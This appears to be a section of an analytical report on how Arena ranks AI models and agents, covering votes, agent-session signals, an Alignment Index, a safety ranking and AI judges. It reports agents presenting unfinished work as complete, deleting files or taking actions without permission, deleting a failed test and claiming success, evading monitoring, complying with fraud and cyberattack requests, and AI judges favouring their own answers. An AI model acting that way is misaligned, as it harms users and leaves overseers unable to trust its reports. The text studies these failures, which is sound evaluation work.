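These newer results also show how much agents have improved since Wang and colleagues' vote, in which the best agents succeeded only about half the time. As both agents succeed in more battles, correctness will decide fewer of them.

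### Software that voters can try

Websites and games should suit voting well, because people can try them before they choose. On Code Arena, the part of Arena that compares software, voters judge whether an application works and is easy to use, as well as how it looks. Users do notice faults. Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, compiled a list of 323 broken features from users' complaints in 67 sessions where people asked Arena's agents to build games.

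The same study, most of whose authors work at Arena, included a training experiment. In November 2026 Arena summarised the result as "+50 Arena points". That summary makes the experiment sound more direct than it was, as if a model had learned to make working software and then won more votes.

Chi and colleagues trained a reward model, a program that predicts which of two websites an Arena voter will prefer, on 20,160 earlier votes. Its input was only recordings of software using the websites, not their code. They then used its predictions to train Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, to build websites that voters would prefer. This training used about 14,000 requests and penalized any website that failed to build or appear on screen. To save money, they made the recordings at this stage with a program that clicked buttons and filled in boxes at random.

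The researchers tested the trained model on 600 other requests. Its websites built successfully 88.5% of the time, compared with 81.3% for a version whose reward model had been given only code. Among websites that built and displayed properly, an AI judge that Arena had calibrated to its own data gave the trained model a win rate 6.7 percentage points higher than the original's. If this means 56.7% instead of 50%, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a lead of 47 points, and Arena's own calibration gives just over 50. Nobody voted on these websites, so the 50-point lead is an estimate of how people would vote.

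AI judges' predictions of real votes give better evidence that votes respond to working software. With only the code, Gemini 3 Flash matched 65.6% of voters' choices. Adding a picture of the opening page raised this to 67.6%, and also adding a recording of the website in use raised it to 69.1%. Information about how a website behaved therefore helped to predict votes, but by only 1.5 points over the code and picture. Another judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, did no better with recordings than without.

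The study probably understates how much voters care about whether software works, because the researchers removed every pair in which a website failed to build, where a working rival has the greatest advantage. But a recording also shows animation and the design of later pages, so some of the 1.5 points may come from appearance.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the developers of the Qwen models, describes a training method that rewards a model for building websites that work when software operates them. It reports that Qwen3.7-Max ranked fourth in live votes on Code Arena at its release, behind only Claude models. This is encouraging, but we can't tell how much the training contributed without comparing the model to a version that lacked it.

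People also want code that follows their instructions. *SWE-IF* (2025) found, across 31 models, that a measure combining whether code works with whether it follows instructions matched human preferences better than either did alone. A program can pass every test but ignore a user's request about how to document it. Some disagreement between votes and coding tests therefore arises because voters notice failures that the tests miss.

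### Votes and actual use

Traffic, spending and retention (the share of customers who stay) depend on price and habit as well as capability, so they are not necessarily better evidence of capability than votes, even though people are committing their own time and money.

Suppose model A wins 60% of its battles against model B but costs ten times as much per request. A company that sorts a million customer e-mails a day will choose B if it does the job nearly as well, and that company could send more requests than thousands of people who prefer A. B would then lead in traffic and A in votes. A could still lead in spending, because a fifth as many requests at ten times the price would bring in twice as much money. All three rankings would be correct, but only the vote ranking compares the answers without regard to cost.

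People also stay with a model because it came with their phone, their employer pays for it, or it holds their old conversations. Arena's battles are free and hide the models' names, so these factors have little influence on the votes. However, the votes don't reflect what customers learn over months, such as whether a service is reliable.

Rising standards also affect retention. If people become harder to please, as Chen and colleagues found, customers may leave a model that is as good as ever. A maker that saw only its own retention figures could wrongly blame the model.

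Flattery can increase a model's usage as well as its votes. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people were more willing to return to a model that took their side. Votes and usage could therefore agree simply because a pleasant manner increases both.

A fairer comparison would involve people who have tried several models on their own work and can switch between them for free. Arena's direct chats come fairly close, since users can choose a model by name without paying, though some may choose a famous model when they would have preferred another model's answers.

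## Scores built from what users do during longer tasks

On 4 June 2026, Arena opened Agent Arena, a leaderboard that scores what happens while a user works with a single unnamed AI agent, sometimes for hundreds of turns. Users do not compare two answers. The agent can search the web, write files and run commands on a computer. The leaderboard ranks the main model, or orchestrator, which decides when to use these tools.

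In one week around the launch, Arena recorded 160,480 tasks. Writing code was the largest category, at 17.5%, followed by looking things up, planning, and work on images and video. Sessions averaged about 16.5 tool calls. Users can often run a program or open a spreadsheet before they react, so they may notice faults that a voter comparing two answers would miss. But Arena's data won't include a mistake that a colleague finds in the spreadsheet the next day.

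### From a working session to a score

Agent Arena began with five signals:

| Signal at launch | What Arena measured |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for a task |
| Praise against complaint | Whether the user's explicit praise outnumbered explicit complaints |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the agent's fix after correcting it |
| Bash recovery | How many more commands the agent needed after causing an error, with a penalty for giving up |
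| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent called a tool that does not exist |

Bash is a program that runs typed commands. The first three signals come from the user's reactions, and the last two come from the agent's interactions with the computer.

Arena picks the model at random for each session, so over many sessions every model gets a similar mix of users and tasks. If users chose their own models, people with the hardest tasks might favour the most famous one, which would lower its success rate even if it were no worse than the others. Arena does not reveal the model's name even after the user gives feedback, which leaves little room for brand loyalty.

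Arena calls its method causal tracing. While the main model is the only part of the agent that varies, the calculation is in essence:

average for model m = Σ(w × y) / Σw, over the sessions assigned to m

effect of model m = average for m − mean of all the models' averages

Here y is the outcome of a session on one signal, for instance 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval. The weight w is smaller for older sessions, whereas a vote rating counts old and new votes equally. Arena calculates an effect for each signal, with a 95% confidence interval, and then averages the effects into a score called net improvement.

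Suppose users approve 70% of model A's tasks, 60% of B's and 50% of C's. The mean is 60%, so the effects are +10, 0 and −10 points. If a fourth model with 80% approval is added, the mean rises to 65% and the first three effects fall to +5, −5 and −15, although none of those models has changed. Their order stays the same, but a drop in a model's score is not enough to show that the model got worse.

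By 13 August, Arena (2026) had used 1,793,983 sessions to rank 49 models. It also listed what each task cost:

| Model | Net improvement | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (High) | +12.19% | $1.78 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol (xHigh) | +10.86% | $1.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (High) | +9.78% | $1.11 |
| GPT 5.5 (xHigh) | +8.90% | $0.97 |
| GPT 5.5 (High) | +7.73% | $0.74 |

The costs come from actual sessions, so they include the extra steps a model takes and the extra turns a user needs before being satisfied. Arena found that some models with low list prices were expensive in practice. It also tested 21 combinations of coding models and harnesses (the software around a model) and found that the choice of harness could change the cost considerably even when success rates were similar.

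#### Sessions that drop out of the average

Random assignment makes the models' full sets of sessions comparable, but a signal may use only some of those sessions. Confirmed success depends on a click, and many users probably never click. Suppose models A and B each complete 600 of 1,000 tasks. With A, a fifth of both satisfied and dissatisfied users click, giving 120 approvals and 80 disapprovals, or 60% approval. B is more pleasant, so a fifth of its satisfied users click but only a tenth of its dissatisfied ones do. It gets 120 approvals and 40 disapprovals, or 75% approval, despite completing the same number of tasks.

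This example applies only if Arena leaves out tasks without a click, as its definition seems to imply. Comparing click rates across models would show whether the problem is serious.

Failures can also distort the comparison. Arena normally keeps the same model throughout a session, but it may switch to another if a response seems likely to fail and break the session. If Arena then credited the first model with the second one's work, the first model's score would be too high. Dropping the session instead would leave one of the first model's failures uncounted.

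### Credit for mistakes

The original steerability signal had a more obvious fault because it measured only whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it. Arena acknowledged on 30 September 2026 that this gave models that made more mistakes more chances to pass and gave no credit for getting things right the first time. The newest leading models needed fewer corrections than others, but the signal did not reflect this advantage.

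In a hypothetical comparison, a careful model and a careless one each receive 1,000 requests. The careful model gets 50 wrong, all of them difficult, and fixes 30 after a correction. The careless model gets the same 50 wrong and fixes the same 30, but it also makes 150 simple mistakes and fixes 140 of them.

| | Careful model | Careless model |
|---|---|---|
| Right the first time | 950 | 800 |
| Mistakes fixed after one correction | 30 of 50 | 170 of 200 |
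| Score under the old rule | 60% | 85% |
| Good turns out of all turns | 980 of 1,050 | 970 of 1,200 |
| Score if every turn counts equally | 93% | 81% |

The careless model wins under the old rule because its mistakes are easier to fix. Random assignment gave both models the same kinds of request, but it could not prevent this result because the old rule compared only the requests each model got wrong, and those differed in kind.

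Under the new rule, Arena evaluates every model turn it can judge, so a good first answer counts. It also gives repeated corrections more weight than a single correction that the model addresses immediately. The last row of the table omits this extra weight. Including it would slightly widen the careful model's lead.

On 12 October, Arena repaired its command-error signal, Bash recovery, which had the same fault. The signal had used only sessions with an error, so a model got no credit for avoiding errors altogether. It also counted any successful command after a failure as a recovery, even an unrelated one. An agent could fail to install a program, list the files in a folder instead, and appear to have recovered.

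The new signal, Bash Reliability, measures failures per command. Arena also now uses an AI judge to detect failures. Its old rules sometimes counted correct tests and empty searches as failures, and missed errors hidden inside chains of commands. The judge considers each command's purpose, its result, the cause of any error, and whether the agent fixed the error within the same command. Many models' scores changed as a result.

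Failures per command is a better measure, but an agent could still lower its failure rate by running more commands. An agent with five failures in 50 commands has a failure rate of 10%. If it successfully ran another 50 trivial commands, such as listing files, the rate would fall to 5% without any better work. Nothing suggests that model makers have done this, and the extra commands would make an agent slower and more expensive. Counting failures per task as well would reveal the padding.

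### Choosing the signals and their weights

Agent Arena resembles the RG Score more closely than a vote rating does. Both combine several kinds of activity on a platform into one number, and the platform decides what counts.

The main difference is that ResearchGate added up what members chose to do, while Arena assigns sessions to models and averages the results. As with vote ratings, extra sessions with the same results would make a model's score more precise, not higher. Arena also publishes definitions of its signals, and it gave reasons when it announced the September and October changes. It promised to publish past scores recalculated under the new rules. ResearchGate members saw their scores jump without explanation.

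Arena's help page, updated on 18 November, is still out of date on two of the signals. It describes Bash Reliability in one place in terms of failed calls and in another as "how few retries it takes to get back to a working command", which was the old rule. Its description of steerability still mentions only responses to corrections.

That same day, Arena introduced the current version of the leaderboard, the Agent Arena Index. It averages four signals with equal weight: task completion (the new name for confirmed success), praise against complaint, steerability and Bash Reliability. The index no longer counts calls to non-existent tools. Arena had said at the leaderboard's launch that it would retire signals as they lost relevance, and leading models may now make this mistake too rarely for it to separate them.

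Dropping a signal can change the order of the models even if their behaviour stays the same, as these invented effects show:

| Effect on each signal | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | +12 | +6 |
| Praise against complaint | +10 | +5 |
| Steerability | +4 | +4 |
| Bash Reliability | −2 | +3 |
| Tool hallucination | −9 | +3 |
| Average of all five | +3.0 | +4.2 |
| Average without tool hallucination | +6.0 | +4.5 |

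B leads on five signals and A on four. A randomised trial can estimate every number in the first five rows, but it cannot determine how much a user's praise should count against a failed command. Equal weights are also a choice, and they do not guarantee equal influence. Unless Arena first puts the signals on a common scale, a signal on which models differ widely will move the average more than one on which they are nearly alike.

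Users' reactions supplied three of the index's five signals at launch, or 60% of the weight, and now supply three of four, or 75%. These three signals probably overlap a good deal, since a user who is pleased with an agent is likely to approve the task, praise the result and accept a correction. The index therefore gives more weight to satisfaction than it did in June, and the evidence that people rate agreeable models more highly applies to much of it.

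Arena also sells a product that it measures. In October it released a version of Max, which sends each job to a suitable model, and advertised "frontier performance in Agent Arena" at 37% less cost than top models. There is no sign that Arena chose its signals to suit Max. But ResearchGate's choice of what to count in its score also served its business, and a company that sets a ranking's weights while selling a product it ranks should expect outsiders to ask how the ranking changes under other weights.

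### The Alignment Index

Arena noticed at the launch that agents occasionally left part of a job unfinished and presented it as complete, and it called this bluffing. A user who believed the agent might click "approve", which would raise the agent's score.

On 8 October 2026, Arena introduced a separate leaderboard, the Alignment Index, for failures of this kind. It uses real agent sessions to measure three things:

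- unauthorised action, in which the agent goes beyond what the user requested or permitted
- false attribution, in which it attributes something to the user that the evidence contradicts
- deceptive completion, in which it says a task is complete when it is not.

The first edition compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 scored among the highest, and newer generations did better than older ones. But Arena found that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they had not.

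These sessions average about 3,300 per model, which is not many for measuring rare failures. If a model fails in 2% of its sessions, the 95% confidence interval extends about half a percentage point either way. The index could easily distinguish that model from one that fails 5% of the time, but not from one that fails 2.5% of the time.

The rates also depend on how serious a failure has to be before it counts. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 coding sessions for Transluce, an organisation that investigates how AI agents behave. She found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of sessions and severe evasion of monitoring in another 2% or so. In one case, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. Including milder exaggerations would have raised the misrepresentation rate, so percentages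 from different studies are hard to compare without knowing how each study defines a failure.

Arena's newest safety ranking is based on judgments by other AI models, not on users' reactions. Arena published a preview covering 15 open-weight models on 3 December, according to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report. Arena took 735 dangerous requests, concerning cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy, from 180,000 real conversations. It ran each request five times on every model in an environment cut off from the internet, and the judging models assessed whether the agent had actually helped.

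The agents complied in about 15% of runs on average, ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. They complied more often with requests for help with fraud (18.9%) than with cyberattacks (11.6%). When an agent began by using a tool, it complied 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% when it first replied in words. In 29.5% of cases, the agent took some action before refusing.

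Repeating a request made a model more likely to comply at least once. MiniMax M3.1 Flash did so within five attempts for 68.3% of the requests. If each attempt had independently had a 44.2% chance of compliance, whatever the request, the figure would have been about 95%, so the model must have consistently refused some requests and been fairly willing to carry out others. All the models faced the same requests, which avoids the problem of users who leave without clicking. But nobody pressed the agent with follow-up questions, and Arena had not yet tested closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini.

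### Provisional ratings from AutoEval

Collecting human votes takes days. Since 30 July 2026, Arena has used AutoEval to supply provisional ratings for text, vision, image generation and coding in the meantime. Arena labels these ratings and updates them once enough people have voted.

AutoEval relies on a reward model trained to give higher scores to the answers people voted for. Arena says it takes real prompts and answers from the live site and has the new model answer the same prompts. The reward model then scores the new answer and the existing one, which produces a simulated vote. Arena adds these simulated votes to human votes on the other models and calculates the rating in the usual way.

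A simulated vote is a probability instead of a simple win or loss:

vote for the new answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of new answer − score of existing answer)))

If the new answer scores half a point higher, it gets 62% of a vote. The whole process takes less than an hour.

Arena tested the method by training a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and then using it to rate models released later. The resulting ranks correlated at more than 0.98 with those from live votes. Individual votes are much harder to predict, but the prediction errors largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons if they don't consistently favour one model.

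In a test on more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better of two models over 90% of the time when their ratings differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15. If the first figure includes the wider gaps, all the mistakes it counts came from pairs between 10 and 15 points apart, where AutoEval's accuracy could be well below 90%. That is still impressive for models so closely matched. But the test covered at most three months, and Arena says people's preferences and the models keep changing.

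Model makers could also use such a program to choose what to release. Arena recommends AutoEval for shortlisting "the most promising models from a large pool" before a full live evaluation. A company could compare 50 variants this way in a few days without showing most of them to voters, so a limit on private variants in live battles would restrain selection less. Companies might go further and train models on votes. Arena used 5 million votes, together with explicit quality criteria, to train the image model FLUX.2-dev, which rose to second place on the live text-to-image leaderboard.

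#### When AI judges rate their own answers

Arena trained a reward model for AutoEval instead of asking a leading chat model to vote. It reports that its text reward model predicts human preferences 8% to 10% more accurately than judges such as Gemini 3 and GPT-5. On 30 September, Arena wrote that chat models used as judges also pick their own responses 70% more often than humans pick them.

If people chose a model's answers in 40% of comparisons, a judge with that degree of self-preference would choose them in 68%. On Arena's scale, this would move the model from 70 points behind its opponents to 131 points ahead.

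Some self-preference could be justified, because a strong model may write better answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, point out that earlier studies relied mainly on subjective tasks, which made this hard to settle. Arena's comparison with human votes helps, since people should also favour a visibly better answer, but it is not conclusive, because a judge might correctly spot errors in a rival's answer that voters overlooked. Tasks with checkable answers would be more decisive, because they could show whether a judge chose its own wrong answer over a rival's right one, which answer quality could not justify.

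AutoEval avoids the most direct form of the problem because its reward model does not compete in the rankings and was trained on votes about many companies' models. If Arena built it from an existing language model, some bias towards that model's style could remain, though training on human votes should reduce it. The larger limitation is that the reward model learns voters' tastes along with their judgement. If people favour long answers or miss a false claim, a program that predicts their votes well will tend to do the same. AutoEval's 0.98 therefore measures agreement with voters, and it would be just as high if AutoEval and the voters were both wrong about which model was more capable.

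Self-preference may matter more for Bash Reliability, where an AI judge decides whether the agent or its environment caused an error. Assigning blame for a failed command is a different task from choosing between two answers, so Arena's 70% figure cannot be used here. But if a judge attributed errors by its own company's models to the environment slightly more often, those models would score higher, and random assignment would not remove the effect. Having judges from several companies classify the same commands would show how large the effect is.
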